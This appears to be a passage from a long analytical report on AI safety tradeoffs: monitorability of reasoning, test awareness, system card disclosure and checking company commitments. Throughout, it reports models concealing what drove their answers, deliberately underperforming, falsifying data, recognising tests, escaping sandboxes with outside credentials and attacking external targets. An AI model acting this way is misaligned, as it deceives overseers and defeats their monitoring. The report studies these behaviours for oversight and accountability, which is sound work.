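Small changes in the score can also be misleading. In tests that add a hint, OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and keeps the problems where the hint seems to have an effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that some problems passed this check by luck, so the monitor lost marks for missing an effect that didn't exist. This error explained an apparent fall in monitorability during one of OpenAI's training runs. The company now uses 60% of the test runs to choose the problems and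 the rest to score the monitor.

Guan and colleagues added corrected scores to the system cards of several older models. They also promised to report monitorability for future frontier reasoning models as long as it remains an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. They released most of the test data, so others can use it on any model whose reasoning they can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used it to test two open models, Gemma and DiffusionGemma, and found them about equally easy to monitor. On one dataset, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing for the monitor to catch. Tests of this kind will have less to measure as models behave better.

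Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind avoid this difficulty in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They have an AI model grade whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. This works on any written reasoning, even when the model that wrote it has done nothing wrong. But a model could write a clear and complete argument that was not its real reason for acting, and the researchers say developers still need separate tests for models that deliberately evade monitoring.

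### Paying for a model that is easier to monitor

To find out what developers give up for monitorability, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of computing power that varied about 100-fold. It then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for a long time could reach about the same capability as a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This is probably because a large model can do more of its thinking in internal calculations and so writes less of it down.

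A developer can therefore gain monitorability by running a smaller model for longer, which takes more computing power. Using the same computing power to let the large model reason for longer would give slightly more capability. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing power and this loss of capability. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, used the term differently, for the improvement a developer gives up by not training directly on a model's reasoning. Too much training of that kind had taught models to hide their intentions while they continued to cheat.

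OpenAI calls the capability loss small, but its experiment did not consider how much longer a customer would wait for an answer. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model did not fit the pattern, so it is uncertain exactly how much capability is lost for a given gain in monitorability. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects as the training, so the smaller model might fall further behind on less familiar work.

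### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only the written reasoning did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, but OpenAI does not treat all of that gain as progress. In one test, Astra scored better because it was worse at concealing a violation rather than less inclined to conceal one.

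Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. It often left out the evidence a monitor needed and sometimes wrote almost nothing. In a few tests, the problem remained even when both models wrote the same amount. For example, when a patient's opinion had shifted Astra's answer to a health question, its written reasoning could give what looked like an independent justification.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a possible explanation when it measured how difficult a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. If the result is roughly right, Astra can do much harder work than Sol without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

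Astra is also better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, it followed them in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This is a bad sign for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to shape what a monitor sees. In earlier research, OpenAI found that models struggled to control their reasoning and concluded that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. In December 2025, OpenAI also reported, based on two training runs, that reinforcement learning did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. But Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

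OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. This is reasonable if the tests of its behaviour are sound, since a better-behaved model gives a monitor less to catch. OpenAI also expects a monitor to be able to detect highly destructive behaviour from the model's actions alone. Subtler misconduct is harder to detect that way, because a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test, for example, may act exactly like one that can't do better.

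OpenAI also wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It could set this limit on a score it already has, but it did not publish a number.

### Which costs developers put a number on

OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. *Safety overview* (2026), its launch statement for the model, says this came "with significant compute cost" but does not say whether that means 2% or 20% of the compute used to run Astra.

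Developers sometimes measure the benefit of a safeguard but not the inconvenience. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, such as before making a purchase. In deliberately tricky office tasks, the policy reduced the share of runs with an unintended harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, which already made far fewer mistakes. The published results do not show how often each agent interrupted the user or how many tasks it finished, so a customer cannot tell whether Astra's 0.4-point improvement is worth the interruptions.

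| Cost | What developers have published as numbers | What they mainly describe |
|---|---|---|
| Lost task performance | Before-and-after tests on early research models such as GPT-3 | Recent products, usually as improvements on the last model |
| Over-refusal | A chart of Astra's results; biology scores with and without refusals | Fewer needless warnings |
| Filters | Anthropic's refusal rates and relative computing costs | Effects on scientists with legitimate requests |
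| Monitorability | OpenAI's scores, by test and length of reasoning | The longer wait for a smaller model |
| Running monitors | No figure in OpenAI's launch statement | "Significant" computing cost for Astra |
| Asking users for approval | Harmful outcomes with and without the policy | Interruptions and unfinished tasks |

Developers seem most willing to publish the cost of a safety measure when it is small or has just fallen. For example, the main achievement of Anthropic's paper on its new filters was to make them cheaper. Published figures are still useful, but when a company publishes none, outsiders usually can't tell whether the cost is large, the company hasn't measured it, or it considers the number a commercial secret.

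### Safety scores that follow capability

Some tests that developers present as measures of safety mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined each model's results on standard benchmarks into one capability score and compared it with the model's scores on various safety benchmarks. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked the capability score. A developer could therefore report progress on safety by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

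Scores for truthfulness and resistance to a fixed set of attacks rose strongly with capability, but scores for bias and resistance to attackers who adapt were much less closely related to it. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and on the risk of helping someone build a weapon.

A safety score that rises with capability can still reflect a real improvement. If a more capable model makes fewer false statements, its users are better off whatever the cause. A reader can estimate how much of the improvement came from safety work by comparing the score with the one predicted from the model's capability. Suppose that in earlier models, each extra point of capability came with two extra points on a safety test. If a new model gains five points of capability and 12 of safety, capability would account for 10 of the 12, and the other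 two may be due to safety work.

Later research suggests the relationship between capability and safety can change with how models are trained. Huang and colleagues tested three reasoning models built from the same base model. Before safety training, the better a model reasoned, the more often it answered harmful questions. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but a pattern found in 2024 among models that mostly answered without reasoning at length may not hold for current ones.

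Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI replaced its standard tests of harmful requests with harder ones because recent models had come close to the maximum score on some of them. Its fixed set of attacks has the same weakness as its harmful-request test. The prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, which OpenAI says helps explain why those models score lower. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise particular attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model not used in training. This precaution is useful, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

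### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, its safety score doesn't measure how it ordinarily behaves. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Astra's system card provides recent evidence from OpenAI and outside testers, who searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

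Using simulated tools, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its programming agent. Astra committed serious violations, meaning actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol.

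Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of evaluation awareness in its own tests. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness and the three days available for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

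OpenAI's check can detect that a model suspects it is being tested only if the model writes that suspicion down. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol, so it may recognise more tests than these figures show. OpenAI justified releasing Astra despite the fall in monitorability by citing evidence of its good behaviour, but that fall also weakens the evidence.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it sometimes attacked outside targets that were not part of its task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had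 correctly concluded that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test. The institute is still investigating this, but it notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

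## What a full disclosure of the tradeoff would contain

A developer usually has results for versions it chose not to release, because it tests a model at several stages of training and with different safeguards. A full disclosure would report those results alongside the released version's, and it would contain eight items.

| Item | What the developer would report | What a reader can't tell without it |
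|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | Each version's date, stage of training and safeguards | Whether a safer or more capable version existed |
| Common tasks | Results for every version on the same tasks | Whether a better score came from an easier test |
| Effort | The attempts, tools, reasoning time and extra training used to bring out each version's best performance | Whether testers missed a capability |
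| Safety results with error ranges | How often each version broke the rules, how often a monitor caught it, how many alarms were false, and how many tests lie behind each figure | Whether a difference is larger than chance |
| Costs | Money, computing power, days of delay and blocked legitimate requests | What the company and its users paid for a safeguard |
| Options rejected | Scores for the versions and safeguards the developer turned down, with its reasons | What price the developer refused to pay |
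| Rule for choosing | The standard, written before the results came in, and who applied it | Whether the developer fitted the standard to the results |
| Internal use | The same results for the models its own staff use | What risk comes from models the public never sees |

A model's name doesn't identify a version precisely enough. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's tests for Anthropic used an early version of the model, which was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. A reader who assumes the two are identical will get the released model's abilities slightly wrong.

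The amount of effort spent affects the results of attacks as well as ordinary tasks. OpenAI ran a jailbreak test in which an attacking model could adjust its approach after each answer, and reported the results by number of attempts. Astra passed at a given number of attempts only if it resisted all of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would resist a single attempt 99% of the time but would resist 100 attempts only 37% of the time. A safety score reported without the number of attempts is therefore almost impossible to interpret.

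The length of a safety delay is easier to report than its effect. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. To work out the effect of that pause, a reader would also need to know which training runs stopped, whether the computers sat idle or did other work, and how much later the models came out.

### A worked example

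Suppose a developer has four versions of a programming agent. The developer gives each version the same 1,000 tasks. It also takes 200 rule violations by each version and counts how many a monitor catches. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Version | Tasks solved | Violations caught | Violations missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 40 |
| B | 78% | 90% | 10 |
| C | 74% | 88% | 12 |
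| D | 65% | 97% | 3 |

B scores better than C on both measures, so the developer has no reason to choose C. Moving from A to B lowers capability by 2 points, and the monitor catches 30 more violations in every 100. Moving from B to D lowers capability by another 13 points, and the monitor catches only 7 more.

The developer releases B, and its system card gives B's two scores. Both are accurate, but the card omits the developer's decision not to give up 13 more points for D. That decision may well be right, but a customer who wants an agent to work unattended on a hospital's computers might have preferred D, and nobody outside the company knows that D exists.

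Releasing B also implies a judgment about how much harm a missed violation does. Suppose each version commits 100 violations in 10,000 tasks. Compared with B, A solves 200 more tasks and lets 30 more violations through, while D solves 1,300 fewer tasks and lets 7 fewer through. B is therefore the best choice only if a missed violation does as much harm as failing between 7 and 186 tasks. If a typical violation is an untidy file, that range looks too high and the developer should have released A. If it is a deleted customer database, the developer should probably have released D. A developer that published its rule for choosing would have to defend a figure for how many failed tasks are as harmful as one missed violation.

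The calculation assumes that all four versions break the rules equally often. If D committed 400 violations instead of 100, the monitor would miss 12 of them, more than it misses with B. A developer that reports only the share of violations caught can make a badly behaved version look safe.

Chance also affects the comparison. If A and B had each attempted a different set of 1,000 tasks, the 95% range for the difference between them would be 2 points plus or minus 3.6, so B might not be less capable than A. Using the same tasks narrows the range. If A solves 50 tasks that B fails, and B solves 30 that A fails, the range is 2 points plus or minus 1.7. B's 2-point advantage over C in violations caught is much less certain, at plus or minus 6 points, because it is based on only 200 violations for each version.

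The choice of tasks can change how much capability the developer appears to give up for safety. On short, easy tasks, the four versions might solve 96%, 95%, 94% and 92%, so D scores only 3 points lower than B. On projects that take a skilled person several days, they might solve 40%, 31%, 33% and 12%. D then scores 19 points lower than B, and C returns to the capability-safety frontier because it solves more than B. A developer can report the long projects to appear to have sacrificed a lot for safety, or the easy tasks to suggest that safety requires little sacrifice.

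Leaving out a version has a similar effect. Without B, making A safer appears to require losing at least 6 points of capability, as C does, instead of 2. Without D, the developer seems to have released the safest version it had.

### Three system cards against the list

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the Google report has 217 pages, and Google also published a 14-page model card.

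The table is based on each card's opening summary and main account of its safeguards. For Google, it is based on the report's section headings and thezvi's review. An item missing from those places may still appear in a later chapter.

| Item | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Fable and Mythos 5.1 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | Partial: mainly earlier models | Partial: one model with two sets of safeguards, and earlier models | Partial: earlier Gemini models |
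| Common tasks | Present within the card; scores from older cards may not be comparable | Present for cybersecurity | Partial: the comparison model changes between tests |
| Effort | Partial: jailbreak results by number of attempts | Absent from the summary | Present: a section on bringing out capability |
| Safety results with error ranges | Partial: 95% ranges for a fixed set of jailbreaks | Partial: uncertainty described in words | Partial: some scores hard to interpret |
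| Costs | Partial: a chart of refusals; no figure for monitoring | Partial: false alarms compared with older models, without a rate | Partial: refusal scores |
| Options rejected | Absent | Partial: a wider safety margin, with no results for a narrower one | Absent from the headings on safeguards |
| Rule for choosing | Partial: thresholds in words | Partial: thresholds in words | Partial: says results met its launch thresholds |
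| Internal use | Present: controls, and a test based on internal tasks | Partial: the model's effect on Anthropic's own research | Unclear from the headings |

The cards are weakest on how much a safeguard reduced the model's usefulness and which alternatives the developer rejected. Anthropic comes closest to disclosing both. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users can access Mythos directly. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, and it acknowledged that its filters would keep blocking some harmless uses. If Anthropic ran Fable and Mythos on the same legitimate biology and security tasks, the difference in their scores would show how much the stricter safeguards reduce performance on legitimate work.

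Anthropic published a relative figure when it released the next version in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Readers need the starting rate to know what this means for users. A 55% fall from 2% of requests would leave 0.9% blocked, while the same fall from 0.2% would leave 0.09%. When Fable blocks a request in these fields, an older Claude model answers instead, so the user loses whatever Fable's answer would have added. Anthropic could measure that too.

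OpenAI may also already have two versions to compare. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. There were therefore versions from before and after the adjustment. Jailbreak scores and refusals of harmless requests for both would show what users lost in exchange for the repair.

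The choice of comparison model can mislead even when every score is correct. Thezvi found that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that Argon did better every time. He considers the sycophancy results the clearest case. Google could avoid the suspicion that it chose whichever comparison favored Argon by giving both older models' scores on every test.

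Anthropic did better in one test of Mythos 5.2. It put the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement since Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance, but the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is only about four scenarios. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 suspected it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

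Few readers can work out from a card what rule the developer used to choose. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of experts to complete difficult biology projects with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it, up from 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5, though no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second biological threshold. Thezvi agrees with the conclusion but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, readers can see that the estimate is rising with each model but can't tell how close it is to the threshold.

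Outside testers don't always agree with the developer. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi reports, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. OpenAI deserves credit for including a result that conflicts with its own. To decide which result to believe, a reader would need to know how hard each tester tried to bring out the model's full capability.

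Developers also change cards after publishing them. OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to the Astra card. On 22 September, it disclosed there that it had corrected some of Astra's scores on health questions because it had set up the tests wrongly. Without such a log, someone who had relied on the original figures could not find out why they had changed.

### Reporting standards

A standard format would let readers compare system cards without searching through hundreds of pages. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document on a model's intended uses, test data and performance for different groups of people. Today's system cards are much longer, but each developer still decides which tests to include and how to present them.

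Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard starts with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain which threat each test relates to, how they built and graded the test, how they tried to bring out the model's full capability, how people perform on the same test, and how the results affected their conclusions. It comes with a three-page template.

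These details would make a card such as Astra's easier to interpret. Astra scored 63.3% for hands-on biological knowledge on only 60 questions, so the 95% confidence interval is about 12 points either way. The score is also hard to judge without knowing how well a trained biologist would do.

But STREAM only covers how to report a test of a dangerous capability, which is one part of the tradeoff. The developer in the worked example could follow it perfectly for version B and never mention version D. A standard for the whole tradeoff would also need to cover the rejected versions, what the developer gave up by its choice, and the rule for choosing. OpenAI has called for shared transparency standards among developers, and thezvi quotes Altman's view that perplexity could contribute to the standards companies agreed to develop under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement they signed in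 September 2026.

### A capability limit that depends on monitoring

OpenAI's proposal of 22 November would link capability directly to safety by requiring developers to reach a monitoring milestone before they lower log-perplexity below a common limit.

Pachocki argues for the limit because he thinks a jump in pretraining research, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not quickly enough to match the full speed-up in pretraining. If he is right, developers that wait for monitoring to improve before they set a limit will set it too late.

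International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. On 30 November, OpenAI gave slightly more detail about the milestone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI suggested that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor models. It did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

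A milestone needs to specify a level of performance. OpenAI's example, a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning, specifies only a type of invention, so a company could meet it with a monitor that works badly. Developers might instead agree that a monitor must catch 95% of serious violations, and raise false alarms on no more than 1% of honest runs, while the model is trying to evade it. Of the four versions in the worked example, only D could meet the 95% requirement. To pass the limit, the developer would have to accept D's lower capability or find a better way to monitor B.

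The milestone is hard to measure because a model may deliberately underperform on the test or hide violations. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers instructed it to. The news site Transformer quotes researchers who warned that misaligned models could lead testers to false conclusions about monitorability. It also reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already underperforming on safety work. His worry doesn't prove that it was, but even a small amount of concealment would make the result misleading. Suppose a model commits 250 violations and hides 50 of them from everyone. If the monitor catches 190 of the 200 that testers know about, it appears to catch 95%, but the true figure is 76%.

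Testers can avoid this error by telling the model which violations to attempt, so they know how many there were. But the model might then not try as hard as it can, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

A monitor that passes would also have to work on stronger models that don't exist yet. OpenAI expects current methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further as log-perplexity approaches 0.70, and expects models to become more aware of tests. Developers should therefore not treat a pass at the limit as permanent. They could allow one small step beyond the limit, test the monitor again on the new model, and return to the limit if the monitor fails.

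The verifier would need the private test text, the base model's predictions and the records of the monitoring tests, and it would need them early. If a developer reports its log-perplexity only after training, a model beyond the limit may already exist by the time the verifier finds out, and staff could use it or a thief could steal it. Since developers can forecast a model's final loss from smaller models, they could give the verifier a forecast before training begins and report the loss during training. Requiring this would make the proposal much easier to enforce, because the verifier could object before the model passed the limit.

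The proposal gives developers a reason to work on monitoring, but its vague milestone gives them just as strong a reason to decide that they have reached it. Setting the test and naming the verifier before any developer nears the limit would remove most of that temptation.

### Objections to publishing so much

Competitors would learn something from a full disclosure. OpenAI acknowledged this when it published its log-perplexity, and Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation whom thezvi quotes, replied that the figures can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. He has a good case for a single score, since a rival can learn from it how far OpenAI has got but not how it got there. Rivals could learn more from results for rejected versions, because they could see which methods worked. But if a method makes models safer with little loss of capability, the public benefits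 when rivals copy it.

A developer could answer much of this objection by publishing the scores of rejected versions six months later, when its rivals would have less use for them. It should not delay the safety results for the released version, because customers rely on that version from the first day.

The risk of helping attackers is a more serious problem, but it applies to only a small part of the list. Descriptions of the violations a monitor missed would teach an attacker a great deal. Developers can send those cases in confidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator and still publish the miss rate, such as 10%, which is of little use to an attacker. The public then has to trust the recipient, as it does with the redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic.

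Developers can make delayed or confidential disclosure more trustworthy by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the complete file, on the day of the model's release. When the file comes out, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches, because any change to the file would produce a different code. This prevents the developer from secretly rewriting the figures after something goes wrong, though it doesn't prove that the original figures were true.

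Developers will also optimise for whatever they have to publish. Version A's monitor catches 120 of 200 violations, or 60%. If the developer adds 200 clumsy violations to the test that any monitor would catch, the score rises to 80%, but nobody is safer. An outside body could reduce this risk by choosing the tests, keeping some of them secret and replacing them regularly. It would also have to run the old and new tests side by side for a while, so that readers could tell an improvement in the model from a change in the test.

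Secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to question, but the pressure remains because a company also sets targets for its own staff.

The last objection is that exact figures give a false impression of certainty. A score of 78% looks precise even if a different set of 1,000 tasks could have produced 75% or 81%. Ranges avoid this problem if the developer says how it calculated them and how many tests it ran. They can also protect commercial information. The developer in the example could report that B scores less than 5 points below A, and that D would have scored between 10 and 20 points below A. A rival would learn little from these ranges about how either version works, but customers could still see that a safer version existed and ask why the company had not offered it.

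## Checking a commitment from public evidence

Outsiders can check an AI developer's promise against its policies, system cards, news reports, court records and the public model. This evidence is often enough to show that the company changed or broke a written promise. It rarely shows that the company gave up capability or speed for safety, because outsiders would have to compare what the company did with a plan that only the company has seen.

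### The procedure

Checking a commitment starts with a dated copy of the promise in the company's own words, because headlines often make a promise sound broader than it is. A copy in a public archive is better than a private one because others can inspect it. The copy proves what the company wrote on a certain day, but not what it did. Test results also need a dated copy. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) preserves the launch results, while a separate leaderboard shows the latest ones.

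The next step is to compare the commitment's text with earlier and later versions. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promise was no longer in the policy. Anthropic called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The policy's main version history did not flag the change, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the new policy did not describe in detail.

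Anthropic broke part of its promise under the 2023 text, but not under the text in force in May 2025. A checker should record both results and the date of the revision. Comparing the versions shows what changed and when, but not why.

Before searching for evidence, the checker should list what would exist if the company had kept its promise. Without a list, it is easier to accept whatever the company publishes as proof. In a policy statement from September 2026, OpenAI said it would "advocate for compatible international approaches" to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, even if that slowed its own field. If OpenAI does this, there should be submissions to governments, testimony and records of meetings. These would not show that OpenAI had slowed down, but it promised only to advocate. The list should also include signs of a breach, such as lobbying against rules on when development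 should slow or stop.

Anyone checking a commitment should look for sources that don't depend on the company. Ten news articles about one executive's essay count as one source, because they all rely on that essay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026 that show where independent evidence comes from. Hugging Face detected a July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The research lab Transluce saw attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

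Outsiders can test some claims on any model the public can use. Artificial Analysis, for example, combines four public evaluations with its own test of whether refusals hold up against common tricks, and also measures whether models answer harmless requests. Tests like these show how the public model behaves on the day of the test, but not how the company's internal models behave.

A result that differs from the company's also does not prove that the company's claim is false. Suppose a company reports that its model answers 1% of harmful requests, and an outsider finds that it answers 12 of 300. At the company's rate, the outsider would expect 3, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the outsider's requests may have been harder to recognise as harmful, or the company may have changed the model since its own test.

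The last step is to record a verdict of "kept", "broken" or "cannot tell", with the date and the evidence that would change the verdict. The first two verdicts require evidence that the company did, or didn't do, what it promised. Everything else is "cannot tell", which will often be the most common verdict. A kept promise may still achieve little. For example, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be difficult for a company determined to game it.

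### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments. Seven of the companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers describe their study as the first comprehensive analysis of these commitments, which would mean that nobody had checked them systematically for about two years.

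The promises were too broad to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They split the promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, published up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

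Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, compared with about half if they had answered at random with the same share of yeses as the final scores. Scoring therefore involved a good deal of judgement, largely because the promises were vague.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Anthropic came second with 80%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

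Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The 17% figure must be right if the paper's other details are correct, because three companies met two of the three indicators and the other two companies above zero can have met only one each, for a total of 8 of a possible 48 points. The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report faults, at 34.4%.

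A high average can also mislead. Companies scored 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them had no audio or image models and received their points automatically. The eight with such models averaged 83.9%.

A company that scores zero may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. Describing a security system in detail can help a thief, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government. A failed search is stronger evidence that a company did not act when the company would have been likely to publicise the action.

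Suppose a checker initially sees a 50% chance that a company runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults. A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so perhaps 95% of companies that have one advertise it. If the checker finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. Now suppose only 20% of companies with an insider-threat programme mention it in public. Finding nothing then lowers the chance only from 50% to 44%. So the low score for outside reporting is more worrying than the even lower score for protecting model weights.

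A company can also earn a point for something it would have done without the promise. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions, for example six months after making a commitment, so that the public can see whether the commitment changed what they did.

### Company safety ratings

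The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more subjects than the White House study and uses newer evidence. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

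Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and the other five a D- or an F. The index also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause unilaterally.

The grades combine a company's safety with its openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. One of them counts whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Neither measures how safely a company builds its models. Five of the nine companies completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

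Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection is reasonable for safeguards that work only while the developer runs the model, such as monitoring users. The objection is weaker against the reviewers' complaint that Mistral had no published safety framework, since a company can write one regardless of how it releases its models.

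eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the grades are averages of expert opinion rather than the results of an audit. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether the experts agreed. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition is also hard to interpret, because the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use. The index is most useful to a checker for the evidence it collects on each company, which anyone can read without accepting the grade.

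### OpenAI's pauses and its withheld model

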